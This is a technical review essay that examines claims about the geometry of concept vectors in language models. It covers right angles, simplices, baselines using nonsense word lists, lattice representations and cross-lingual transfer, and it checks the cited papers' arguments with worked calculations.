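Park and colleagues prove that ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal are perpendicular without mentioning averages. They show that ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal steers from other animals to mammals, and note that steering toward "animal" must not change this contrast. They then conclude from the property of the causal inner product that the two vectors are perpendicular. This conclusion treats a steering vector as a step between words, which the definitions alone do not guarantee. If "eagle" were at (2, −1, 0), ℓ_animal would still be (2, 0, 0), but ℓ_mammal would have to be (1.2, 2.4, 0). Both vectors would meet the steering conditions, but the angle between ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal would be 108 degrees. The theorem therefore needs the causal inner product as an assumption beyond the definitions.

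Three more right angles follow from the first:

| Perpendicular vectors | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A type, and the step between two of its subtypes | animal; mammal⇒bird |
| The step between two types, and the step between two subtypes of one of them | plant⇒animal; mammal⇒bird |
| Two successive steps down the hierarchy | animal to mammal; mammal to dog |

The first of these comes from subtracting the equation for "mammal" from the one for "bird", and the second from a similar subtraction. For the third, a type is at a right angle to the step to its subtype, so the squared length of the step is the subtype's squared length minus the type's. The squared lengths of the two successive steps from "animal" to "dog" therefore add up to that of the direct step, and by Pythagoras' theorem the two steps meet at a right angle.

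### Categories as simplices

Park and colleagues represent a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} by the shape whose corners are the vectors of its members. They show that this shape is a simplex (a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can give the members any combination of probabilities. If the three vectors lay on one line, moving along that line could not make "fish" more likely without also changing the odds between "mammal" and "bird".

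The simplex result was a theorem in the main text of the first version, which Park and colleagues released in June 2024. In the final version, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, it is a proposition in an appendix, and the main text refers more generally to polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and any number of corners.

### Estimating vectors for 957 concepts

For large-scale tests, Park and colleagues used WordNet, which groups English words by meaning and records which groups are subtypes of others. They added plurals, verb forms and capitalised forms, and kept the groups with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. This left 593 groups of nouns and 364 of verbs. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens, and its word vectors have 2,048 entries.

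Their estimator is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding a direction that separates groups. For the words of a concept, let m be the average whitened vector and S the covariance matrix. The estimate points along S⁻¹m, which gives less weight to directions in which the concept's words differ. Its length is the average projection of the words onto that direction. Most lists are much shorter than 2,048 words, so S has no inverse, and Park and colleagues stabilise it by shrinking it toward a simpler matrix. The plain average m also worked as an estimate, but the words' projections onto it varied more.

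Park and colleagues fitted each vector to 70% of the concept's words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts that g(y)·ℓ_w/‖ℓ_w‖² is 1 for words with the attribute and 0 for others. For the words used in fitting, the average is 1 by construction. For most concepts, the held-out words also averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out average fell to about 0. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.

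The words in each list clearly have something in common in the real model, but this comparison doesn't show that it is their meaning. "Dog" could be in the fitting set while "dogs" and "Dog" are in the test set, and the paper doesn't mention keeping forms of a word in the same set. Gemma's vocabulary also contains code, word fragments and many other languages, so a vector that only detected English nouns would separate mammal words from most random tokens. Shuffling removes both effects along with the meaning. Lists of unrelated English nouns with their real vectors would be a better control.

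### Steering from plants to animals

Park and colleagues also computed the effect of adding a contrast vector, scaled to length 1, to a context vector. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log odds over all word pairs.

| Steering vector | Change for its own words | Subordinate contrast | Change for the subordinate contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
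| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, then, steering changes the intended contrast and hardly affects the subordinate one. The theory is less accurate for individual pairs. It predicts no change in the log odds between any mammal and any reptile, but the changes have a standard deviation of 1.22, close to the 1.41 expected for pairs of random tokens.

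The large changes for the intended contrasts are also weaker evidence than they look, because Park and colleagues tested the vectors on the same words they used to fit them. Whitened word vectors have a typical squared length of 2,048. For two lists of 100 unrelated words each, the difference between the average vectors has a length of about √(2 × 2,048/100) ≈ 6.4. Adding that difference, scaled to length 1, would raise the log odds of the second list's words over the first's by about 6.4 on average, which is more than the change for plant⇒animal.

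### Emotions, nonsense and an untrained matrix

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles and simplices are trivial results of whitening in a high-dimensional space. The article appeared in the same conference's blog track and expanded an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*.

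Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on new word lists. One set covered six emotions, including joy ("mirth", "bliss") and sadness ("anguish", "melancholy"). Another had five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each. One of these began "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", and another began "sandwich", "yo-yo", "plank". The plots for both sets looked much like those for animals, with similar right angles and simplices. They also replaced Gemma's word vectors with an untrained random matrix and got the same geometry for the animal categories.

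A short calculation makes the nonsense plots less surprising. The average of 100 unrelated whitened vectors has a length of √(2,048/100) ≈ 4.5. Each of the 100 words contributes to this average, so their projections onto it are also about 4.5, while those of other tokens are about 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Any 100 words therefore form a cluster about 4.5 standard deviations from the rest of the vocabulary if the plot shows the same words that were used to compute its axes.

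A reader commenting on the post made a related point. The animal axis is computed from a list that includes the mammals, so mammal words will score high on both the animal and mammal axes whatever the model has learned. The nonsense categories overlap in the same way, and the reader asked why anyone would expect them to look different.

Simplices are even easier to obtain. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Golechha and colleagues add that in 2,048 dimensions a further random vector will almost never fall inside such a shape. Park, the first author of the original paper, replied that its contribution was to define vectors with a length, from which the shapes follow. Park wrote that the words of each category should in theory concentrate at the corners, but in practice are slightly dispersed. This prediction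 is more demanding than predicting the shape alone, but a plot of the words used in fitting does not test it well.

### What whitening does to word vectors

One of two errors in Golechha and colleagues' theoretical argument is the claim that the definition of a causal inner product would allow a rule that gives zero for any two different vectors. No inner product can do this. If a is a nonzero vector, then a and 2a are different, but their inner product is twice that of a with itself, which is positive.

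They also claim that whitening makes all word vectors exactly perpendicular if the vectors have at least as many entries as there are words. Whitening makes the entries uncorrelated over the vocabulary, which is different from making the word vectors perpendicular. The vectors cannot all be perpendicular, because whitening first subtracts their average, so they add up to zero. If k words have vectors in general position with at least k − 1 entries, whitening turns them into a regular simplex, and the cosine between any two is −1/(k − 1). Three words form an equilateral triangle, as in the earlier vocabulary without "reine", and their vectors from the centre are 120 degrees apart. For six words, the cosine is −0.2.

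Correcting this error still doesn't make the right angles useful as evidence. In a regular simplex, every word has the same length and every two words have the same inner product. Let v be the average of a list of N words and u the average of any part of that list. Every word on the list has the same inner product with v, because v averages that word with N − 1 others that all have the same inner product with it. Since u and v are averages of words on the list, they also have this inner product with v, so v·(u − v) = 0. The right angle between a type and the step to its subtype therefore holds exactly for any nested lists, including nonsensical ones.

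Golechha and colleagues illustrate the argument with six tokens, a to f. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and make a the only "lant", a kind of blegg. They represent "blegg" by the sum a + b + c. If the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the inner product of this sum with the difference between "lant" and "blegg", a − (a + b + c), is 1 − 3 = −2, so the two are not at a right angle. With the average (a + b + c)/3 in place of the sum, the inner product is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so they are. The example therefore works only with the vector lengths required by the original theory.

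Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot turn its vocabulary into a simplex. For this case, Golechha and colleagues rely on the fact that random vectors in many dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular. Whitening also supports their argument because it fixes the average squared inner product over all pairs of tokens at 2,048, whether or not the model has been trained. For vectors of typical length, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.022, the same as for random vectors.

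They can still differ in which words are aligned. Suppose the average cosine between pairs of 500 animal words is only 0.02. Their average vector would have about 11 times the squared length it would have if the words were unrelated. A held-out animal word would have an average projection of 0.91 on the scale where the theory predicts 1, compared with 0 for unrelated words. A category can therefore have a strong shared pattern even when the cosines between its individual words are small. Tests on held-out words can detect this pattern, which is not visible in plots of near-right angles.

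### Whether joy and sadness should be opposites

Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to have opposite vectors because they are opposites in meaning. They took the near-right angle between the two vectors in their plot as a sign that whitening destroys meaningful structure. They also objected that whitening would make it impossible to steer in both directions.

Park replied that the plot showed joy words in a plane defined by sadness and all emotions, so nobody had estimated a vector for joy. Using the critics' lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, and of 0.68 between sadness and the vector from joy to sadness. The cosine of 0.22 is about ten times the standard deviation expected by chance, so the joy and sadness vectors are neither opposite nor perpendicular. In the later version of their critique, the critics instead say that the individual joy words should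 cluster around a negative value on the sadness axis.

The theory treats sadness as an attribute that words either have or lack, so it predicts that "bliss", like "table", should score zero on the sadness axis rather than below zero. Using opposite vectors for joy and sadness could also hurt a language model's predictions. If the joy vector were the negative of the sadness vector, a change of context that made joy words less likely relative to neutral words would make sadness words more likely. But a plumbing manual should make both kinds of word unlikely, and "She was overcome with" should make both more likely.

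Adding ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness still moves the output from sadness to joy, and subtracting it does the reverse. Subtracting ℓ_sadness alone should only make sad words less likely. The positive cosine of 0.22 is consistent with both lists naming emotions, but some of it could come from both being lists of English nouns.

### The baselines that Park and colleagues added

Park agreed that the first version lacked baselines and pointed to those in the second. The final paper compares the angle between a type and the step from that type to its subtype across several conditions. With the real types and subtypes, the cosines were close to 0, but not under the ordinary dot product, so the result depends on whitening.

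One baseline replaces the correct type with a randomly chosen one, for instance pairing "mammal" with "scientist" instead of "animal". The cosines were then far from 0, and Park and colleagues concluded that high dimension alone did not explain the right angles. But unrelated vectors would also give cosines far from 0 in this test. For perpendicular vectors u and r of equal length, the cosine between u − r and r is −1/√2 ≈ −0.71, because r appears in both vectors with opposite signs.

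Another baseline shuffles the word vectors but keeps the lists, which makes the categories nonsense. The right angles persisted because nested lists are enough to produce them, as an appendix to the paper shows. Suppose a parent list has N words, n of which make up the child list, and all the words are perpendicular with squared length d. The parent's average then has squared length d/N. Its inner product with the child's average is also d/N, because each of the n shared words contributes d/(Nn). Since these two values are equal, the parent's average is perpendicular to the difference between the child's average and its own.

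Park and colleagues then broke the nesting by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each list. The cosines moved to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 with the real ones. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that the right angles reflect meaning.

The value of −0.2 is roughly what one would expect from unrelated words. The parent's average now has a squared length of d/(0.7N), but its product with the child's average is still d/N in expectation. For plain averages, the cosine works out as

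−0.3 / √(N/n − 0.4),

which is −0.24 if the parent list is twice as long as the child list and −0.14 if it is five times as long.

Real animal words avoid this shift if they share a component, because their average then depends much less on which words are in the sample. With N = 500, n = 250 and an average cosine of 0.1 between words, the expected cosine is about −0.04 instead of −0.24. So the 70% test detects that the words on a list have something in common that shuffling removes. A component shared by all English nouns would have much the same effect.

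The cosines near 0 also show that subtypes do not differ much in how strongly they express their type. If mammals scored much higher than other animals on the animal vector, the angle for "mammal" would be well below 90 degrees. This is partly automatic, though, because if several subtypes make up the whole parent list and all the vectors are plain averages, the products v·(u − v), weighted by the number of words in each subtype, must add up to zero.

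### Which results survive

In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues say the observation about random concepts weakened the empirical claims about right angles. They consider the reply's contrast with random vectors largely trivial, for the reason given above, and don't discuss the 70% test. They do credit the work with partly solving the problem that many concepts have no word pairs.

| Result | With nonsense lists or shuffled vectors | Does it survive? |
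| --- | --- | --- |
| A concept's own words form a cluster | Also happens | No |
| Categories form simplices | Also happens | No |
| Right angle between a type and the step to its subtype, full lists | Also happens | No |
| The same right angle with separate 70% samples | Cosines around −0.2 | Yes, as evidence that listed words share a component |
| Held-out words project close to 1 | They project close to 0 | Yes, but word forms and English nouns may contribute |
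| Related categories have similar vectors | Siblings are nearly perpendicular | Yes |

Cosines between concept vectors were higher for noun groups that are close together in WordNet, such as "mammal" and "bird". After shuffling, only types and their own subtypes remained similar, because their lists overlap. This last result is the strongest, since a component common to all English nouns would make distant categories similar too and so could not produce this pattern.

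Under the exact theory, the vectors for siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" should be at right angles. Bird words lack the attribute "mammal", so their product with ℓ_mammal should be zero. If ℓ_bird is an average of bird words, its product with ℓ_mammal is then zero too, as it is for (2, −2, 0) and (2, 2, 0) in the invented model. Park and colleagues instead present the similarity between siblings as a prediction of their theory, because both vectors contain the animal vector. The positive cosines show that Gemma's word vectors reflect the hierarchy, and also that they depart from the idealised rule that all words outside a list have equal scores.

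Word statistics may be enough to explain this similarity. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that how often two words appear near each other in text falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet. They studied word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from such co-occurrences, and derived the main axes along which the vectors should vary if co-occurrence depended only on WordNet distance.

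Their example is a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The first axis separates words only by their level in the tree. The next separates the plant branch from the animal branch, and later axes separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. In Nava and Wyart's exponential fit to this example, the variation along the plant/animal axis is about 2.7, compared with 1.8 for each of the finer splits. The broad split is stronger because all the words in both branches contribute to it.

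Nava and Wyart found this order in the word vectors of both word2vec and Gemma-2B. Word2vec is not a large language model and isn't given a hierarchy in training, so related categories can have similar vectors without a special mechanism for representing types and subtypes. They conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, a type of neural network, to find interpretable directions in a model's activations. Park and colleagues warn that the directions for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" may be hard to separate because they are so similar. They suggest looking for "animal" and "mammal minus animal" instead.

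### Concepts as sets of attributes

Each entry in a word list has to be a single token, so the method cannot represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out. A list also records which things belong to a concept, but not why.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) starts from attributes instead. It draws on formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that begins with a table of objects and their attributes. A concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, where no other object has all of those attributes. For example, the birds in a table might be exactly the objects that have feathers and lay eggs.

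In the geometric version, each attribute m has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m. An object with vector v has the attribute if v·d_m ≥ τ_m, which places it on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where several such conditions hold at once. Adding a condition shrinks the region. For example, the region for "eagle" can lie inside the region for "bird" because an eagle must meet every condition for a bird and also be able to hunt.

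Any two concepts then have a meet, the most general concept that falls under both, and a join, the most specific concept that covers both. An ordered collection in which meets and joins always exist is called a lattice. Xiong proves that directions and thresholds always produce one, but notes in the proof that this is a standard result once the table of objects and attributes is fixed. Random directions would also produce a table and hence a lattice, so the theorem is not evidence of what models have learned. That evidence has to come from checking whether the table is correct.

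Xiong tested this on five areas of WordNet. GPT-4o proposed attributes such as "can fly" and "lays eggs" and decided which objects have them. Each object's vector was an average of final-layer activations over its tokens and synonyms, so the method could handle names with several tokens. The theory of the causal inner product instead describes the word vectors γ(y). Xiong estimated the attribute directions with linear discriminant analysis and placed each threshold halfway between the average projections of objects with and without the attribute.

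The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1. F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are right with the share of true cases found. "Mean" is a simpler baseline based on average vectors.

| Area | Attributes: fitted / mean / random | "Is a kind of": fitted / mean / random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 82.5 / 63.7 / 45.3 | 77.1 / 66.7 / 47.3 |
| Plants | 82.4 / 63.3 / 47.3 | 70.4 / 63.8 / 47.6 |
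| Food | 80.1 / 68.1 / 46.4 | 75.4 / 55.7 / 33.3 |
| Events | 71.5 / 63.9 / 48.6 | 68.3 / 59.1 / 50.2 |
| Cognition | 75.0 / 68.4 / 50.1 | 69.6 / 56.8 / 49.8 |

The fitted directions recover attributes well above chance, especially for physical things. Gemma-7B gave similar results, and Mistral-7B scored slightly lower. On the plant hierarchy, Mistral-7B's fitted directions scored 57.1, below the mean baseline's 60.5. Larger versions of LLaMA-3 improved modestly on physical areas and more on abstract ones.

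To predict whether A is a kind of B, Xiong checks how strongly A expresses the attributes that are prominent in B. Each concept has a profile π of its average projections onto the attribute directions, scaled to length 1. The score is an average of σ(π_A(m)) over the attributes m, weighted toward those that are strong in B. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since no entry of a profile can exceed 1, the score cannot exceed σ(1) ≈ 0.73, even when A and B are the same concept. The score can therefore rank candidates, but it is not a literal degree of inclusion.

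The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. By Xiong's definition, a meet must satisfy the attributes of both concepts, so its profile should take the larger value for each attribute. But the formula in the tests takes the smaller value for meets and the larger one for joins. If zebras have stripes and horses do not, the formula leaves stripes out of the meet, "both a horse and a zebra", and includes them in the join, which is supposed to cover both animals.

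Xiong reports that this method ranked the correct meets and joins higher than the baselines did on pairs of concepts that share both a subtype and a supertype in WordNet. However, the published examples look more like lists of related words than meets and joins. The top results for the meet of "dog" and "wolf" include "puppy", "terrier" and "beagle", none of which is a wolf, and those for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony" and "foal". For the join of "dog" and "wolf", "canine" and "predator" are sensible answers, but the list also contains "pet".

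## Whether the geometry holds inside the network and between languages

The measurement and intervention theorems apply only to the context vector. The remaining layers first have to turn an activation h at an earlier layer into a context vector f(h), and f is a complicated nonlinear function. Adding a vector δ to h changes the log odds of a counterfactual pair by

[f(h + δ) − f(h)]·[γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))],

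which generally depends on h as well as on δ.

### Why the theorems stop at the last layer

Adding the same vector at an earlier layer can change only gender in one context but both gender and language in another. Suppose the four-word model, in its original square coordinates, had an earlier layer with activations (a, b), and the next layer turned each one into the context vector (a, b + max(0, a − 1)). Adding (0.5, 0) to the activation (0, 0.5) moves the context vector from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), which makes the output more female without changing the language. Adding it to (1, 0.5) moves the context vector from (1, 0.5) to (1.5, 1), which also raises the log odds of "roi" over "king" from 1 to 2.

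For small changes near an activation, a matrix J approximates the effect of the later layers. A word-side direction γ̄ at the output then corresponds to Jᵀγ̄ at the earlier layer. In this example, the language direction corresponds to (0, 1) when a is below 1 and to (1, 1) when a is above 1. A concept with a single direction at the output may therefore have a different direction one layer earlier depending on the context.

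The theory covers only the end of the network, but most people who use probes and steering vectors work in the middle. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments often find the clearest linear structure there. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, worked best at layer 15. Several of the nonlinear arrangements in their survey, such as numbers lying along a spiral, come from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem.

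The result also depends on the choice of concept. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for whether a disc was black or white were right 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Another study in the survey found that a linear map could turn the activation for a subject into that of a related object if the two often occurred together in the training data. This worked for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives.

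### Twenty-eight pairs of languages

Marinov and colleagues looked only at the network's output but tested more languages than the LLaMA-2 study. They used four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). The 28 possible language pairs, plus three concepts unrelated to language, such as male⇒female, made 31 concepts in total. The models were Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

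When the test with left-out word pairs was repeated in Qwen3-4B, most translation pairs extended further along their language direction than random pairs of tokens did. The signal was clear for English and French and for German and English. It was weaker for Dutch and Swedish, though still above chance.

Every direction that involved French or Spanish also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while male⇒female and German⇒English did not. Italian⇒Portuguese separated them too, although the passages were in neither language. Marinov and colleagues attribute this to similarities between the languages. Shared spellings alone could explain it. The word for "sea" is "mar" in both Spanish and Portuguese but "mare" in Italian and "mer" in French, so Spanish text can raise the score of a token on the Portuguese list.

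Under the causal inner product, most pairs of language directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. Marinov and colleagues focus on the exceptions, which followed known relationships between languages. Directions involving German also overlapped with capitalisation, as they did in LLaMA-2.

The theory does not require most of these right angles. The 31 concepts form 465 pairs, of which 378 consist of two language contrasts. No two language contrasts are causally separable, so the definition does not constrain those 378 angles. The theory does require right angles between language contrasts and concepts that are causally separable from them, such as male⇒female.

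Unrelated points would produce much of the observed pattern, as with the verb forms in LLaMA-2. If the eight languages' average word vectors were all equally far apart, the 168 pairs of contrasts that share a language would have cosines of 0.5 or −0.5, and the other 210 would have cosines of 0.

Marinov and colleagues found that the four languages in each family formed a shape like a tetrahedron, roughly perpendicular to the direction for the family. They take this as a sign that the models represent families and their members hierarchically. But the nonsense categories in Gemma formed the same kind of shape, and nesting lists inside a larger list is enough to produce the right angle. Marinov and colleagues do not report a comparison with random word lists.

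Similar languages also lay closer together within each tetrahedron. This could be a real effect of grammar or meaning, but shared tokens would produce it too. For example, "problema" is a word in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and a model has only one vector for each token. If two lists of N otherwise unrelated words have m tokens in common, their average vectors have an expected cosine of m/N, or 0.25 if a quarter of the words are spelled the same.

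Contrasts that cross from one language family to the other give a better test. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish have no language in common, but both go from a Germanic language to a Romance one. If each language's average vector were the sum of a part shared by its family and an equally long part of its own, with all the parts perpendicular, the two contrasts would have a cosine of 0.5. In LLaMA-2, they were nearly perpendicular, so any part shared by a family must be short in that model.

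Adding the corresponding steering vectors to context vectors shifted the log odds of translation pairs in the expected direction, but Marinov and colleagues had little success controlling the language of generated text. They attribute this to words that span several tokens and to the model generating text one token at a time.

### Carrying a concept from one language to another

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer a concept direction between languages. The usual method, orthogonal Procrustes analysis, finds the rotation or reflection that best aligns one set of vectors with another. Their version whitens the vectors first, aligns them, and then reverses the whitening for the target language:

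v₂ = S₂^(1/2) Qᵀ S₁^(−1/2) v₁.

Here v₁ is the concept vector in the source language, Q is the rotation, and S₁ and S₂ are matrices, each computed from the word vectors of one language's tokens. The method works well if v₂ has a high cosine similarity with the concept vector estimated directly in the target language.

As a control, Acharya and colleagues replaced the axes of S₁ and S₂ with random perpendicular axes but kept the variances along them. They repeated this with five sets of random axes. If the real axes carry useful information about concepts, they should do better than random ones. The test covered all 68 combinations of 17 models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) and four language pairs.

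| Method | Share of cases where it beat plain alignment | Average change in cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whitening with the real axes | 50.3% | +0.0009 |
| Whitening with random axes | 51.0% | +0.0010 |

The two versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that the real axes gave no measurable advantage, and that any benefit of whitening probably comes from damping the high-variance directions. But whitening beat plain alignment in half of the cases, as expected by chance, so there was hardly any benefit to explain.

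### What the transfer test refutes

The result is evidence against this method of cross-lingual transfer, but it is much weaker evidence about the causal inner product itself, for several reasons that go beyond the paper's discussion.

The theory does not predict that whitening helps with this task. If gender has a word-side direction, the step from "roi" to "reine" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", so no rotation is needed. The idea that a rotation relates the two languages comes from other work on aligning languages. The test also did not measure whether separable concepts were perpendicular.

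The matrix roots may be the wrong way round as well. Whitening multiplies word vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) but context vectors by Cov(γ)^(1/2). The formula above applies the inverse root to v₁. This is correct if v₁ is a difference between word vectors. If it is a difference between activations, the formula should be

v₂ = S₂^(−1/2) Qᵀ S₁^(1/2) v₁.

The paper is unclear about which kind of vector was transferred. According to its methods section, concept vectors come from activations, but according to an appendix, they come from the word matrix.

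The choice can greatly change the angle between concept directions. In the changed coordinates of the four-word model, the context-side directions of gender and language are (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are 135 degrees apart under the dot product. Multiplying both by Cov(γ)^(1/2) makes the angle 90 degrees, while multiplying by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) makes it 162 degrees, further from a right angle than before.

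S₁ and S₂ also keep the average word vector and include a ridge term of 0.1 times the identity matrix. This term has more effect when the variances are small. If a model's word vectors had a typical length of 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the average variance per direction would be about 0.00024, roughly 400 times smaller than 0.1. The ridge term would then dominate most of the matrix, and whitening would have almost no effect with either real or random axes. That would also give success rates near 50% and tiny changes in cosine.

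The method chose each language's tokens by their script, which distinguishes Russian from English but not French from English. The two matrices for the English–French pair may therefore have been almost the same.

### Directions with high and low variance

While analysing the failed transfer, Acharya and colleagues ranked the axes of the word matrix by the variance of the word vectors along them, then calculated the share of each concept vector's squared length on each axis. Concept vectors from activations lay mostly along the low-variance axes, while differences between word vectors tended to lie along the high-variance ones.

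Their main measure, the Gini deviation, is zero if a vector's squared length is spread over the axes in proportion to their variance, and negative if the low-variance axes hold more than their proportional share. They computed concept vectors from activations by giving the model the words of each pair on their own and averaging the final-layer differences between paired words. The average Gini deviation over the 27 concepts from the LLaMA-2 study and all 17 models was −0.282.

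The right baseline is the score of a random direction, which is below zero because a random direction is spread evenly over the axes. In the nine Qwen models for which Acharya and colleagues report this baseline, random directions scored between −0.161 and −0.207 and concept vectors scored between −0.216 and −0.396, so the effect is real there. But the concept vectors in OLMoE (−0.076), Llama-3.2-1B (−0.140) and Llama-3.2-3B (−0.159) scored closer to zero than any of the random directions in Qwen.

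A second measure leads to a similar conclusion. It is the share of total variance covered when axes are added, from highest to lowest variance, until they hold half of the concept vector's squared length. The average was 0.926 for concepts and 0.758 for random directions. But the two were equal to three decimal places in Llama-3.2-3B, and concepts scored lower than random directions in Llama-3.2-1B and OLMoE.

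Subtracting activations could itself create the pattern, because it cancels anything the two words have in common. Acharya and colleagues therefore tried two methods that do not subtract:

| Method | Model | Gini deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Gemma-2-2B | −0.230 to −0.240 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Gemma-2-9B | −0.276 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.193 |
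| Linear probes | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.167 |
| Linear probes | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.185 |

These values are all negative, but random directions in Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.175, almost the same as the probes. The value for features in Llama-3.1-8B also lies within the range of values for random directions in the Qwen models. Probes on Gemma-2-9B failed, with 50% accuracy on 25 of the 27 concepts. The evidence beyond simple differences is therefore strongest for the features in Gemma.

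Acharya and colleagues tested word vectors from four models. Concept differences had Gini deviations between +0.046 and +0.103, compared with −0.071 to −0.124 for random pairs of tokens. Concept pairs therefore differ more along the high-variance axes than random pairs do.

### The formula already predicts a split

Acharya and colleagues describe this as a "dual geometry" and suggest that the network rotates concepts into the low-variance directions as it processes a text. They did not measure how the pattern develops from layer to layer. The relation between the two sides of a concept may explain the pattern more simply, but the paper does not consider this.

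By the covariance formula, a concept's context-side direction is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄. If the word-side direction has a share gᵢ of its squared length on an axis with variance sᵢ, the context-side direction has a share proportional to gᵢ/sᵢ² on that axis. Dividing by the squared variance moves the direction toward the low-variance axes. In the changed coordinates of the four-word model, the shares on the high-variance axis are:

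| Concept | Word-side direction | Context-side direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 72% | 5% |
| Language | 95% | 28% |

A random direction would have a share of 50% on average. Both concepts therefore show the split that Acharya and colleagues found, even though this model has no layers in which anything could rotate.

The same should happen in larger models. The difference between two random tokens has, on average, a squared length along each axis proportional to the variance sᵢ on that axis. If a word-side direction is spread in this way, the share of its context-side direction's squared length on each axis is proportional to 1/sᵢ. For example, if two axes have variances of 10 and 1, the first axis has 91% of the word-side direction's squared length and 9% of the context-side direction's.

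This makes the split unsurprising but does not prove that the formula explains the measurements. The activation for the single word "queen" helps the model predict what follows it, while the theory's context-side direction comes from contexts that make "queen" itself more or less likely as the next word. The sparse autoencoder features also come from earlier layers, where the formula has no theoretical basis. A better test would calculate Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ for each concept and compare it with differences between suitable pairs of contexts.

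The split also depends on the coordinates. In the square version of the four-word model, the word vectors have the same variance in every direction, so there are no high- or low-variance axes to compare. The measurements were made on the weights that training produced, and another set of weights that makes identical predictions could show a different split.

### Perturbations and parts of speech

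Acharya and colleagues propose that high-variance directions carry grammar, so a model can change concepts along low-variance directions without disrupting its sentences. To test this, they split each concept vector into parts along the 10% of axes with the highest variance, the 10% with the lowest, and the rest. They added either the high- or low-variance part to the activations at four layers in the second half of the network and measured the rise in perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages.

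| Model | Steering strength | Rise from high-variance part | Rise from low-variance part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 18,000% | 59,000% |

The high-variance part did significantly more damage in the first three models. In the last two, the difference was not significant, and at a strength of 20 the low-variance part did far more damage in Qwen2.5-3B. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they chose which strengths to highlight after seeing all the results. The rises for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are so large that both parts must have badly disrupted the models' predictions.

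Even where the expected difference appears, grammar may not be the cause. At the output, moving a context vector a distance of 1 along an axis changes the tokens' scores, and the variance of those changes across tokens equals the variance of the word vectors along that axis. In the four-word model, this variance is 2.62 along one axis and 0.38 along the other. A step of the same length therefore changes the scores more along a high-variance axis, whatever the axis represents. The experiment added its vectors before the last layer, but the residual stream carries much of an added vector forward to the output.

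In the second experiment, Acharya and colleagues tested directly for grammatical information by training probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from final-layer activations for 6,585 English tokens. The table gives the probes' accuracy using the 10% of axes with the highest variance, the 10% with the lowest, random sets of the same number of directions, and all directions.

| Model | Highest | Lowest | Random | All |
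| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.4% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 62.5% | 60.2% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 85.9% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 56.0% | 53.6% | 53.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.2% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.7% | 57.6% | 55.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2% | 58.6% | 57.5% | 81.3% |

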